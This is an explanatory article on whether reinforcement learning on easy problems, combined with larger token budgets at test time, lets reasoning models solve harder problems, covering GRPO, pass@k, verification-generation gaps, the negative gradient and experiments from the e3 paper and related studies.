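# Extrapolation in reasoning models: can reinforcement learning on easy problems, plus more thinking at test time, solve harder ones?

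## What is claimed when a reasoning model is said to extrapolate?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems with known answers, a program checks each attempt, and training then makes successful attempts more likely. The model learns only from problems it sometimes solves, and every attempt must fit within a fixed length. The extrapolation hypothesis is that this training teaches reusable steps, such as proposing, checking and revising an answer, which the model can later combine into longer sequences. A model trained on easy problems at a modest length could then solve harder ones by writing more. Researchers disagree about how far this is true, partly because they use "extrapolation" to mean several different things.

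### How a model learns from its own attempts

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before giving its answer. In an example from the RLHF Book's lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20. It goes through the small numbers in turn, rejects 4 because it is 2 × 2, and keeps a running total (2 + 3 = 5, 5 + 5 = 10 and so on) until it reaches 77, which it gives as its answer. Trace length is measured in tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, each about three quarters of an English word. Traces on harder problems run to thousands of tokens and often change direction partway. In a trace from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, a model partway through solving an equation with nested square roots writes "Wait, wait" and begins the algebra again from the original equation.

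A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a loop in which the current model produces several rollouts for each problem in a batch, a checker scores them, an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters, and the adjusted model produces the next batch of rollouts. Researchers call the model a "policy" when they treat it as a chooser of next tokens, and they call this training on-policy reinforcement learning because the attempts come from the current model. Nobody shows the model a correct solution, so it has to produce one itself before there is anything to reinforce.

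The usual score is an outcome reward, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. The training budget is the maximum number of tokens a rollout may use, and a rollout that reaches this cap before giving an answer normally scores 0. The test budget is the same kind of limit applied when someone uses the finished model. Developers can set the two independently. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, it capped rollouts at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and at 65,536 afterwards, and both accuracy and response length jumped at the switch. The jump suggests that the old cap had been cutting off useful work, but it isn't an example of extrapolation because the training budget also increased.

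To turn scores into an update, many developers use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each rollout with the other rollouts on the same problem. If a group has *n* rollouts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the advantage of rollout *i* is its reward minus the group mean:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

The update raises the probability of a rollout with a positive advantage and lowers it for one with a negative advantage. The lowering is called the negative gradient, and it is important to the proposed mechanism. DeepSeek's original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the size of the adjustment but not its direction.

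If 2 rollouts in a group of 8 are correct, the mean reward is 0.25, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the two correct rollouts and less likely to repeat what it did in the other six.

Now suppose that none of the 8 rollouts is correct. The mean is 0, every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0, and the update from this problem is zero. The model does not learn to avoid the 8 failed approaches, because no rollout did better or worse than the others. A group with 8 correct rollouts also produces no update, for the same reason, but in that case the model has little left to learn from the problem. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the set of problems with almost no successes the "dead zone".

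A problem need not be impossible to sit in that zone. If the model solves it once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that a group of 8 contains any success is

$$1 - 0.999^8 \approx 0.008,$$

or about 0.8%. Roughly one group in 125 teaches the model anything. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general formula. With a success rate of *p*, a group of *n* holds both right and wrong rollouts with probability 1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For groups of 8 this peaks at 99.2% when the model solves the problem half the time, and for very small *p* it shrinks to about *np*. So the method gets a steady signal from problems of middling difficulty and almost none from the problems a developer would most like the model to learn.

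A related quantity, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds. Ordinary accuracy is pass@1. With a success rate of *p*, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the once-in-1,000 problem has a pass@8 of 0.8%, a pass@128 of 12% and a pass@1,000 of 63%. In practice nobody knows *p*. Researchers draw *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and compute

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

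which is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* include a correct one. One success in 128 attempts gives an estimated pass@8 of 8/128, or 6.25%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains why the obvious shortcut, putting the measured success rate into the first formula, will not do: it comes out too low on average.

Pass@k helps to separate two possible effects of training. If pass@1 rises but pass@k at large *k* does not change, the model has probably become more reliable at finding solutions it could already find, which researchers call sharpening. If pass@k at large *k* also rises, the model can now solve some problems that were out of practical reach before. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) use pass@256 as a working measure of where a model's ability ends.

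### Why not simply train on longer and harder problems?

Extrapolation matters largely because developers can't train on every problem at every length, and long outputs make training slow. Gholipour and colleagues collect earlier measurements in which generating rollouts took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time of a training step, with the highest share coming from tasks with long outputs. Their own smaller measurements gave 49%, rising to 58% when the traces were longer. The update commonly waits for every rollout to finish, so much of the hardware sits idle until the slowest ones are done.

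*Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) adds that long rollouts make training less effective. Its other argument, which would hold even if computing were cheap, is that whatever training budget a developer picks, someone will later bring the model a problem that needs more.

Hard problems waste compute in a different way, because a group whose rollouts all fail uses tokens without producing an update. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained with 8 rollouts of up to 16,384 tokens each, so one failed group can use about 131,000 tokens. For a problem with a success rate of one in 1,000, this means up to 16 million tokens for each group that produces an update. Hard problems are not rare. When Qu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, 32 attempts at each problem in the mathematics collection DAPO-MATH-17K, it solved fewer than half of them.

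Some training systems discard these problems. *DAPO* (2025) describes "dynamic sampling", which keeps drawing problems until the batch contains only those with both right and wrong rollouts. This let the system reach the same performance faster. But as Qu and colleagues point out, such filters discard the hard problems, so anything the model learns about them must come from another source. Extrapolation from easier problems could be one such source, and it would require little extra training.

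### One hypothesis, three claims

Qu and colleagues test part of the idea that a model can learn reasoning behaviours on easier problems and, given a larger token budget, combine them to solve harder ones. They suggest that if training on easy problems yields a model that can use extra tokens to chain several strategies together, on-policy reinforcement learning might strengthen this habit without a special exploration method. They credit the idea to *e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which defines extrapolation as improvement on hard problems as a model keeps thinking past the maximum token budget used in training, and attributes it to chains of attempts and checks. In an essay, Setlur and Kumar, who both worked on *e3*, write that systematic chaining, done right, should let the trained model solve hard problems simply by running for longer.

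That is at least three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Budget extrapolation is the claim that a trained model's accuracy keeps rising when its token budget at test time exceeds its training budget. Under Wu and colleagues' formal test, a model "can extrapolate" if its accuracy is higher at the larger test budget than at the training budget. This is a low bar, because a model can pass even if its accuracy soon stops rising. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B with a cap of about 8,000 tokens and tested it on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. It passed, scoring 50.4% at 8,000 tokens and 56.5% at 16,000, but its score was still 56.5% at 32,000 and 64,000.

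A flat curve like that counts against budget extrapolation, but it is ambiguous on its own because the remaining problems may be beyond the model at any length. Comparing it with the curve for the base model, the model before this training, resolves the ambiguity. In the same experiment, the base model's accuracy rose from 9.2% at 8,000 tokens to 78.8% at 64,000, so there was still much to gain from writing more. Rising curves need the same comparison, because if the base model's accuracy rises just as steeply with extra tokens, the rise can't be attributed to reinforcement learning.

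Difficulty transfer, the claim about skill, is that training on easier problems improves performance on harder ones. Evidence against it would be a model that, after training on easy problems, does no better on hard ones than its base model does at the same test budget. The budgets must match because if the trained model gets 32,000 tokens and the base model gets 8,000, any difference between them may come from the extra tokens. A gain can also be real without supporting the stronger reading, that the model has learned to chain skills in new ways. If training lifts a problem's success rate from one in 1,000 to one in 50, the practical improvement is large, but sharpening would produce it too, with no new chaining of skills. Evidence for the stronger reading has to come from pass@k at large *k*, or from looking at what the model does in its longer traces.

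The remaining claim is that including easy problems in the training set helps the model make progress on hard ones in the same set. In theory, this follows from difficulty transfer. If practice on easy problems raises a hard problem's success rate from one in 1,000 to one in 50, the share of 8-rollout groups with at least one success rises from 0.8% to about 15%, and the hard problem begins to provide its own training signal. This reasoning assumes that updates from the easy problems don't interfere with learning the hard ones, but they may. The claim fails if a model trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems solves no more of the hard ones than a model trained on the hard ones alone, which is what Qu and colleagues report.

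Their result does not rule out the other two claims. A model that stalls on hard problems during mixed training might still solve some of them if it is trained on easy problems alone and then given four times as many tokens. A model might also improve on hard problems within its training budget but gain nothing from a longer one. When a study reports that a model "extrapolates", the reader has to check whether the researchers varied the test budget, the difficulty of the test problems, or the mix of problems in training. Several experiments vary two of these at once.

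### What makes a problem easy or hard

Claims of extrapolation depend on the distinction between easy and hard problems, which researchers draw in different ways. Qu and colleagues call a problem hard for a given base model if its measured pass@k is approximately zero for a sufficiently large *k*, and easy otherwise. For their hard set, they kept problems that the base model failed in all of 128 attempts, each with up to 32,000 tokens. This definition suits the question well because it picks out the problems on which on-policy training gets no reward. It also means that a problem can be hard for one model and easy for a larger one.

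A problem that is "hard" in this sense may still be solvable. If the model's true success rate on a problem is one in 1,000, it has an 88% chance of failing all 128 attempts, and even at one in 100 the chance is 28%. When Qu and colleagues scored the base model on the finished set, 0.57% of attempts succeeded. The label "easy" covers an even wider range, from problems solved on nearly every attempt to those solved a few times in a hundred. Cai and colleagues use finer bands, based on whether the first correct answer comes on attempt 1, within attempts 2–8, 9–32 or 33–256, or not at all in 256. A problem first solved on attempt 200 therefore counts as within the model's reach under their scheme, but not under a cut-off of 128.

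Other studies grade problems by how well a different model does on them. In one analysis in *e3*, Setlur and colleagues call a mathematics problem hard if QwQ-32B fails it in all 32 attempts. Elsewhere they sort their training problems into three equal groups by the accuracy of another 32-billion-parameter model. The model they trained for their main results had 1.7 billion parameters. It may never solve a problem that is easy for a 32-billion-parameter model, so "trained only on easy problems" may not describe the same kind of training set in *e3* as in *POPE*.

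A third approach counts steps. In Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers into an equation that hits a target, Setlur and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of terms. This fits the hypothesis directly, since longer chaining ought to help with problems that have more steps. In natural problem sets, however, the number of steps does not reliably predict which problems models get wrong. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) analysed the results of thousands of language models on standard tests using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate together. The rank correlation between the number of reasoning steps and difficulty for models was 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but −0.08 on MATH, a set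 of harder problems. Kordi and colleagues also found that earlier studies of training at one difficulty and testing at another contradict each other, and they suspect this is partly because the studies relied on human judgements of difficulty.

Number of steps and success rate are not interchangeable measures of difficulty, even where they agree. *Ladders of Thought* (2026) reports that problems with more steps have lower success rates across three models of different sizes, yet easy-to-hard training worked markedly worse when problems were ordered by success rate than when they were ordered by steps. More thinking may also widen the gap between what is hard for models and what is hard for people. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that as GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning budget grew, the problems it failed matched less closely the ones that people find hard.

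Measured difficulty also depends on the token budget, and this is the problem most likely to mislead in studies of extrapolation. Before any training, Zavidnyi and colleagues' Qwen3.5-4B solved 0.3% of AIME attempts with about 4,000 tokens and 78.8% with about 64,000. Every attempt at the smaller budget hit the cap, so problems the model can usually solve looked nearly impossible. Qu and colleagues warn about the same effect and allow up to 32,000 tokens per attempt when grading difficulty to avoid it. They also find that training on such falsely hard problems often goes smoothly, because the model only has to compress reasoning it can already do. A study that grades problems at a short budget, trains on the ones that look easy and then tests at a long budget can therefore report a large gain on "hard" problems even if the model only needed more tokens to finish.

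## Why would reinforcement learning lead a model to chain attempts and checks?

An outcome reward doesn't directly reward checking, so training can make checking more common only if traces with checks succeed more often than traces without them. Setlur and colleagues argue in *e3* (ICLR 2026) that this happens when a model is better at checking answers than at finding them. The negative gradient then pushes the model towards longer chains of attempts and checks. The paper supports this argument with a simple probability model, a toy problem and experiments on small language models.

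### When checking is easier than solving

In the number puzzle Countdown, checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reaching 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4. Finding a solution means searching through many combinations of numbers and operations, but anyone shown (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 can confirm it in three short steps. A model that is better at checking answers than at producing correct ones has a verification-generation gap. *Mind the Gap* (2024) defines this gap, for any pairing of a generator with a verifier, as roughly the improvement that comes from giving more weight to the outputs the verifier scores highly. The gap is zero if the verifier's scores carry no information.

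For some tasks, checking an answer is little or no more reliable than producing it. To confirm the product of two five-digit numbers, a model without a calculator has to multiply them again or do a long division, and either is about as error-prone as the original calculation.

Setlur and colleagues treat the gap as one case of a model being unevenly good at different skills, and their Definition 3.1 covers the general case. Take two operations on text, *p* and *q*. In Countdown, *p* might write a candidate equation and *q* might work out its value and compare it with the target. Let *r*(τ) be the reward for a trace τ, and let detect(*f*, τ) count how often operation *f* occurs in it. A model π chains the asymmetric skills *p* and *q* if

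$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[r(\tau)\mid \text{detect}(q(p(\cdot)),\tau)>0\big] \;>\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[r(\tau)\mid \text{detect}(p,\tau)>0\big],$$

even though some optimal model never uses *q*. In words, traces with at least one checked attempt earn more on average than traces with at least one attempt of any kind. The condition about the optimal model makes checking dispensable in principle. A perfect Countdown player would write down the right equation at once, and checks are worth their tokens only to a player who makes mistakes.

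Every checked attempt is also an attempt, so the inequality means that traces with checks succeed more often than traces without them. This correlation could hold even if the checks did nothing, for instance if a model checked mostly on problems it found easy. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models do re-examine their answers more on easy problems than on hard ones. A correlation may be enough for reinforcement learning to increase checking, since the update makes whatever the rewarded traces contain more likely, but it isn't enough for extrapolation, because extra checks will solve harder problems only if they catch real errors.

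Setlur and colleagues grouped Countdown traces by the number of attempts and checks in them, and the longer chains had higher pass@k at every *k*. They also compared different ways of dividing the same number of attempts, such as one trace with 16 or two traces with 8 each. As training went on, the single long trace improved relative to the separate shorter ones.

### What repeated guessing can achieve

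The argument uses a probability model called the *p*ᵏ model. A solver makes up to *k* guesses in sequence, checks each one perfectly, and stops at the first correct one. If each guess fails independently with probability *p*, the solver succeeds with probability 1 − *p*ᵏ. This is the pass@k formula with *p* as the failure rate instead of the success rate. When each guess fails 90% of the time, the solver succeeds 10% of the time with one guess, 65% with up to ten, and 88% with up to twenty.

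Training can improve this result by lowering *p* (better guesses) or raising *k* (more guesses). If the solver can't check its guesses, only better guesses help. A solver that has ten candidates but can't tell which is right has to pick one at random, so it is right 10% of the time, the same as if it had stopped after the first.

Real checks fall somewhere between perfect and useless. The following extension is an illustration and doesn't come from *e3*. Suppose the checker always accepts a right answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability *f*, and the solver submits the first answer that passes. Each guess then ends the search correctly with probability 1 − *p*, ends it wrongly with probability *pf*, and leads to another guess with probability *p*(1 − *f*). Adding up the chances of a correct ending over *k* guesses gives

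$$\text{success}(k)=\frac{1-p}{(1-p)+pf}\,\Big(1-\big[p(1-f)\big]^k\Big).$$

As *k* grows, the bracket on the right approaches 1 and success approaches the fraction in front. With *p* = 0.9, the figures are:

| Wrong answers the checker accepts | 1 guess | 10 guesses | 20 guesses | Unlimited guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (*f* = 0) | 10% | 65% | 88% | 100% |
| One in ten (*f* = 0.1) | 10% | 46% | 52% | 53% |
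| Half (*f* = 0.5) | 10% | 18% | 18% | 18% |

If the checker accepts half of all wrong answers, the gains stop before the tenth guess. A larger token budget makes no difference after that, because the solver has almost always stopped already, usually on a wrong answer.

The ceiling on the solver's success rate drops quickly as problems get harder. When correct guesses are rare, it is close to (1 − *p*)/*f*, the chance that a single guess is correct divided by the checker's false-acceptance rate. If one guess in 1,000 is correct, a checker with *f* = 0.1 limits the solver to about 1%, however long it writes. To solve that problem half the time, the solver would need a checker that accepts only about one wrong answer in 1,000. So a checker that works well enough on easy training problems can be far too lenient for hard ones, even if its error rate stays the same.

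The same ceiling appears in work on sampling many solutions and submitting one that passes a check. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, extends it to checkers that also reject some right answers, where the limit is the share of accepted answers that are right. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on programming tasks by accepting solutions that passed a basic set of tests and then running more thorough ones. Weaker models had more wrong solutions among those that passed the basic tests, and for many of these models no amount of resampling could match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong model.

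### Where the probability goes after a wrong answer

A gap explains why longer chains would earn more reward, but not how a model that usually stops after one attempt starts to write them. Setlur and colleagues attribute that change to the negative gradient.

A failed rollout that finishes within the training budget closes with an end marker, the token that tells the system to stop generating. The negative gradient lowers the probability of every token in that rollout given the text before it, and so makes the model less likely to stop at the point where it stopped. Since probabilities must add up to 1, something else has to become likelier. A language model assigns each possible next token *v* a score *z*ᵥ, and converts the scores into probabilities πᵥ. For a sampled token *y* with a negative advantage *A* and a step size η, the scores change by

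$$\Delta z_y=-\eta|A|\,(1-\pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_v=+\eta|A|\,\pi_v \quad (v\neq y).$$

Each alternative's score therefore rises in proportion to the probability it already had. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) also found this proportionality in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, and describe the result as a redistribution guided by the model's prior beliefs.

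Suppose that after a wrong answer a model assigns 60% probability to the end marker, 30% to "Wait" and 10% to some other word. One exaggerated training step, with η|*A*| set to 1, changes these to 44%, 44% and 12%, so the model becomes much more likely to check its answer. If it had started with 60% on the end marker, 1% on "Wait" and 39% on the other word, the same step would give 41%, 1% and 58%. The model would stop less often but still almost never check. The negative gradient strengthens alternatives that were already likely, which is why Setlur and colleagues regard skills already present in the base model as a precondition.

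If the longer traces reach correct answers more often, they earn reward, and the positive gradient makes them even more likely, which creates a feedback loop. Setlur and Kumar add that this can happen even when the base model is very unlikely to produce a long, coherent chain, because training can lengthen the chains gradually.

GRPO limits this loop in two ways. A failed rollout may contain sound checks, and the negative gradient lowers their probability along with everything else, so checking becomes more likely overall only if it is more common in successful rollouts. And since a group of rollouts that all fail produces no update, the push towards longer chains comes only from problems the model sometimes solves. That fits a hypothesis about learning from easy problems, but it also means that problems the model never solves don't reinforce chaining, even though solving them depends on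 it most.

### A toy model of longer search

To study the process in isolation, Setlur and colleagues built a problem with 100 ordinary actions, one of them correct, and a separate action that stops the run. The policy is a bigram model, so it chooses each action based only on the previous one. A run earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the correct action, and 0 if it stops too early or uses up its 100 steps. Checking is perfect because a run ends as soon as it reaches the correct action. At the start, stopping is the most likely single action and the correct action is the least likely, with a chance of very roughly one in 20,000 at each step.

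With the negative gradient, the probability of stopping fell and the average run grew from 15 steps to 45. Once runs were long enough to occasionally reach the correct action, the positive gradient became dominant. The policy then learned to go straight to that action, so reward rose while length fell. When Setlur and colleagues masked the negative gradient, neither reward nor length increased.

The policy in this toy problem therefore learns the answer and no longer needs to search. Because the problem has only one correct action, it can show how search lengthens during training but not whether searching carries over to new problems. Setlur and colleagues don't see search get shorter again in their language models, and they suggest that shortcuts to the answer are much harder to find there.

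Their Theorem 5.1 covers another effect of the negative gradient, which is to make the policy try a wider range of actions. It uses entropy, defined as

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a),$$

which is low when one action has nearly all the probability and high when many actions share it. Suppose that the likeliest action, *a*₁, is wrong. Then a small enough step with the negative gradient raises entropy with probability at least π(*a*₁), which is the chance that the policy samples *a*₁ and receives the penalty for it. Under further conditions, the size of the increase depends on the square of the difference between the two highest probabilities. Without the negative gradient, entropy stays the same unless the policy happens to sample the correct action. The example with "Wait" at 30% behaves as the theorem predicts, since its entropy rises from 0.90 to 0.98.

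The condition on *a*₁ matters because, as Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, stronger penalties on unlikely tokens in failed rollouts reduce entropy by pushing probability back towards the most likely tokens. The proof also gives every wrong action an advantage of −1 even when no attempt succeeds, so the theorem predicts exploration in a situation where GRPO provides none.

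### The experiments on Countdown and multiplication

Setlur and colleagues tested the role of the gap on Llama 3.2-3B. They trained it on 40,000 Countdown puzzles of three to six numbers, with training budgets of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. Larger budgets produced longer traces and better scores. Models trained at the two smaller budgets also kept improving when the test budget was 8 to 16 times their training budget.

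On multiplication of two five-digit numbers, by contrast, raising the training budget from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens improved the score, but raising it again to 4,096 did not, and trace length fluctuated without approaching the cap. At test time, 16 times as many tokens raised accuracy by at most 2%.

Setlur and colleagues next taught the model to check its work by fine-tuning it on multiplication traces from stronger models, which they had prompted to verify each step where possible. In one trace they print, the fine-tuned model solves 347 × 583 by multiplying 347 by 3, by 80 and by 500, then rechecking each partial product before adding them up to get 202,301. When they trained this model with reinforcement learning, its traces grew longer and its accuracy rose with the test budget, much as in Countdown.

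This is the most direct evidence that the starting model matters, because the task is the same in both cases. Setlur and colleagues overstate the comparison when they describe it as having "all else being held equal". The fine-tuning traces were correct solutions by stronger models, and they could have taught a more careful method of multiplication as well as the habit of checking. Fine-tuning a third model on the same traces with the checks removed would help to separate the two. Their count of checks is also rough, because they split each trace at blank lines and can count a paragraph that checks nothing.

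The Countdown result has a similar complication, because it started from a version of Llama 3.2-3B that Gandhi and colleagues had already fine-tuned. In their own experiments, the plain model reached only about 30% on Countdown after reinforcement learning, while Qwen-2.5-3B, a model of similar size that already checked and backtracked, reached about 60%. Llama caught up with Qwen when they first trained it on example traces that contained checking and backtracking, even when every trace ended in a wrong answer. When the examples were placeholder text of the same length, it reached only 30–35%.

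Evaluating a Countdown equation is easy, so the plain model presumably had little trouble checking an answer when asked. But it did not tend to check without being asked. A verification-generation gap is therefore not enough by itself to start the loop. The model must also already check its work some of the time, as the "Wait" example would suggest.

### Removing the negative gradient

Setlur and colleagues tested what the negative gradient contributes by comparing ordinary GRPO with a masked version that sets the updates from failed rollouts to zero. On Countdown puzzles with five numbers, the masked version stopped lengthening its traces and adding attempts, and it scored lower. It also tried fewer distinct equations during training. On mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR collection, the number of checks fell during masked training, and more traces ended in endless repetition when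 the test budget exceeded the training budget. On the hard problems in that collection, doubling the test budget widened the lead of the model trained with the negative gradient.

On the multiplication task, the effect of masking the negative gradient depended on the starting model. Masking made little difference to accuracy or the number of checks in the model that rarely verified. When the model had already learned to verify, ordinary GRPO increased the number of checks and reached much higher accuracy, while the masked version did neither. Neither the checking habit nor the negative gradient was enough on its own, as the proposed mechanism predicts.

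Masking removes the penalty on every token in a failed rollout, but the mechanism mainly concerns the end marker. A model could also benefit from the negative gradient by avoiding bad steps, so masking only the penalty on the end marker would test the idea more directly.

Other groups have separated the two halves of the update in larger models, with mixed results. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on failed rollouts alone. This raised its pass@1 on the AIME 2025 competition from 6.1% to 10.0%, close to GRPO's 10.3%. Its pass@256 was 53.3%, compared with 46.7% for the base model and 43.3% after training on successes alone, but the competition has only 30 problems, so these gaps amount to two or three problems. On the larger MATH test set, training on failures left pass@256 at the base model's 96.9%, while training on successes reduced it to 91.2%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that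 the negative gradient refines what a model already knows and doesn't add new behaviour. That conclusion fits the formula for where the probability goes better than it fits the idea that this gradient leads to strategies the base model lacks.

Tang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on three models. Training on successes alone made answers shorter and training on failures alone made them longer, as the mechanism implies. But training on failures alone didn't help consistently across models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got worse when trained on either successes or failures alone, and Qwen3-8B-Base began producing garbled text when trained only on failures. Training only on failures keeps moving probability away from bad answers, but doesn't ensure that it moves toward useful ones.

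### Longer traces can have a duller cause

The mechanism predicts longer traces, but longer traces alone don't show that it is at work, because GRPO in its original form can lengthen them for another reason. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that GRPO divides each rollout's contribution to the update by the rollout's length, so a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Training then favours longer wrong answers over shorter ones, whether or not the extra text is useful. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that people have mistaken this growth for a model learning to reason. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) disputes the simple version of this explanation, because a longer response adds terms to the sum as well as increasing the divisor, but it still concludes that a negative advantage is enough to encourage longer responses.

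It is less clear how much this bias matters in practice. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that its effect in GRPO is not very significant, because the contributions from right and wrong rollouts roughly balance. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used a version of GRPO that reduces the bias to repeat its comparison between training on successes alone and training on failures alone, and found the same performance trends.

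The bias affects some of the evidence in *e3* more than the rest. The toy problem averages the loss over the length of each run, so some of the rise from 15 steps to 45 may come from the averaging. In the masking experiments on language models, Setlur and colleagues removed the bias by giving every token equal weight. They also counted distinct equations, which padding wouldn't increase. Those counts and the accuracy at longer budgets are their main evidence for real chaining, and the length curves add little to it.

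### Do real attempts and checks behave like the model's?

The *p*ᵏ model assumes that guesses are independent. In one Countdown trace from Setlur and colleagues, the solver has to reach 466 from 14, 37, 56, 61 and 65, and succeeds at its 24th numbered step. Seven of the earlier steps add the same five numbers in different orders, so they all end at 233. Repeated guesses use tokens without adding another chance of success. If four guesses out of ten repeat earlier ones, the success rate in the 90% example falls from 65% to 47%, the rate for six guesses.

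Dependence between attempts can also help if a solver learns from failed ones. Setlur and colleagues compared the probability their model gave to a new Countdown attempt with and without the previous attempt in view. The difference, which would average about zero if attempts were independent, grew during training. The trained model also became less likely to repeat the attempt it had just made. For a model that uses its failures this way, the *p*ᵏ formula could be too pessimistic.

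Problems also differ in difficulty, so an average success rate overstates how much repeated guessing helps. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% on 128 problems from the MATH collection. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The measured success rates for individual problems imply only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them. More guesses solve most of the problems of middling difficulty but very few of the hard ones.

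Perfect checking is the less realistic assumption. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three small Qwen2.5 models to judge whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. The models were right 46%, 60% and 64% of the time, while random guessing would score 50%. Reinforcement learning on solving problems changed those figures by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 percentage points. If that holds more widely, outcome rewards can teach a model to check more often without making its checks much more accurate, and the ceiling set by false acceptances stays about the same.

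Chen and colleagues also trained the models only to judge their own solutions. Their accuracy at judging rose to between 62% and 70%, and they became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. The largest of the three averaged 38.4% across six benchmarks, compared with 38.9% after ordinary training, and used about a quarter as many tokens. Better checking can therefore help a model reach an answer more directly, and doesn't have to lengthen its chains.

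Studies of trained reasoning models find that most checks don't change the answer. Kang and colleagues tested eight such models on five mathematics benchmarks and examined the part of each trace that followed the first complete answer. More than 90% of the checks there kept or restated the answer, and usually under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. These checks used 17–48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) similarly found that 85–95% of rechecks only confirmed earlier reasoning. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), the checks DeepSeek-R1 made after answering fixed only five failed answers, all by correcting their formatting.

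A high rate of confirmation is partly to be expected, because a good check confirms a right answer and these models were often right first time. The *p*ᵏ model depends on how often they replace a wrong answer, and the small gains in accuracy suggest that they don't do so often. *FoE* (2026) gives a reason to expect little from long chains in particular. After the first solution in a trace, models reflected less often and less deeply, and superficial edits or refusals to correct became more common than true corrections. So *f* may rise with each new guess, which would make the ceiling lower than a constant *f* implies.

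Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on traces that contained either one candidate answer or six, keeping the total number of training tokens the same. Training on six made the models about 4 points more accurate. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later corrections for 0.3. The models learned by imitating finished traces, without reinforcement learning, but the result shows that practice with long chains can improve *p* while barely increasing the gain from a larger *k*.

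Checks made partway through an attempt look more useful. Kang and colleagues' method excludes them because it starts counting only after the first complete answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that when local checks led to an explicit correction, the share of correct steps rose from 64% before the correction to 84% after it. The corrected steps were also more likely than the originals to contribute to a correct final answer.

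Local checks could help with harder problems in a way that the *p*ᵏ model doesn't describe. If a solution needs 20 steps and each is right 95% of the time, the whole solution is right 36% of the time. If checking raises each step to 99%, the whole solution is right 82% of the time, with only one attempt at the full problem. The checks in the multiplication traces are local, while those in Countdown traces mostly test complete guesses. Longer traces earn more reward on both tasks, but possibly for different reasons, and a model trained on one kind of checking may not be good at the other.

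## Does training on easy problems raise accuracy on harder ones when more tokens are allowed?

Most open reasoning models stop gaining accuracy when they are allowed to write for longer than they could in training. If reinforcement learning had taught them to chain attempts and checks, their accuracy should have kept rising. Setlur and colleagues tested ten of these models on AIME 2025, sampling 16 responses to each problem at up to about 32,000 tokens, and then truncated the responses to measure accuracy at smaller budgets. Scores generally levelled off at about 16,000 tokens, although 32,000 was only 1.5 to 2 times the models' training budgets. The models developed with reinforcement learning did not extrapolate clearly better than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was trained to imitate a stronger model's traces. Reinforcement learning alone is evidently not enough, and Setlur and colleagues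 argue that extrapolation depends on which problems a model trains on and how many tokens it is allowed for them.

### Easy problems against a full mixture

To test this, Setlur and colleagues used the easy, medium and hard thirds of the DeepScaleR mathematics collection, as graded by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, they trained the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B on the easy third alone, on the easy and medium thirds, or on all three in equal parts.

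With 32,000 tokens at test time, the model trained only on easy problems scored highest on AIME 2025. It beat the model trained on the full mixture, even though the mixture's hard problems resemble AIME problems and include a few from earlier years of the competition. This result is the most direct evidence for the whole hypothesis, because it combines easy training problems, harder test problems and a test budget four times the training budget.

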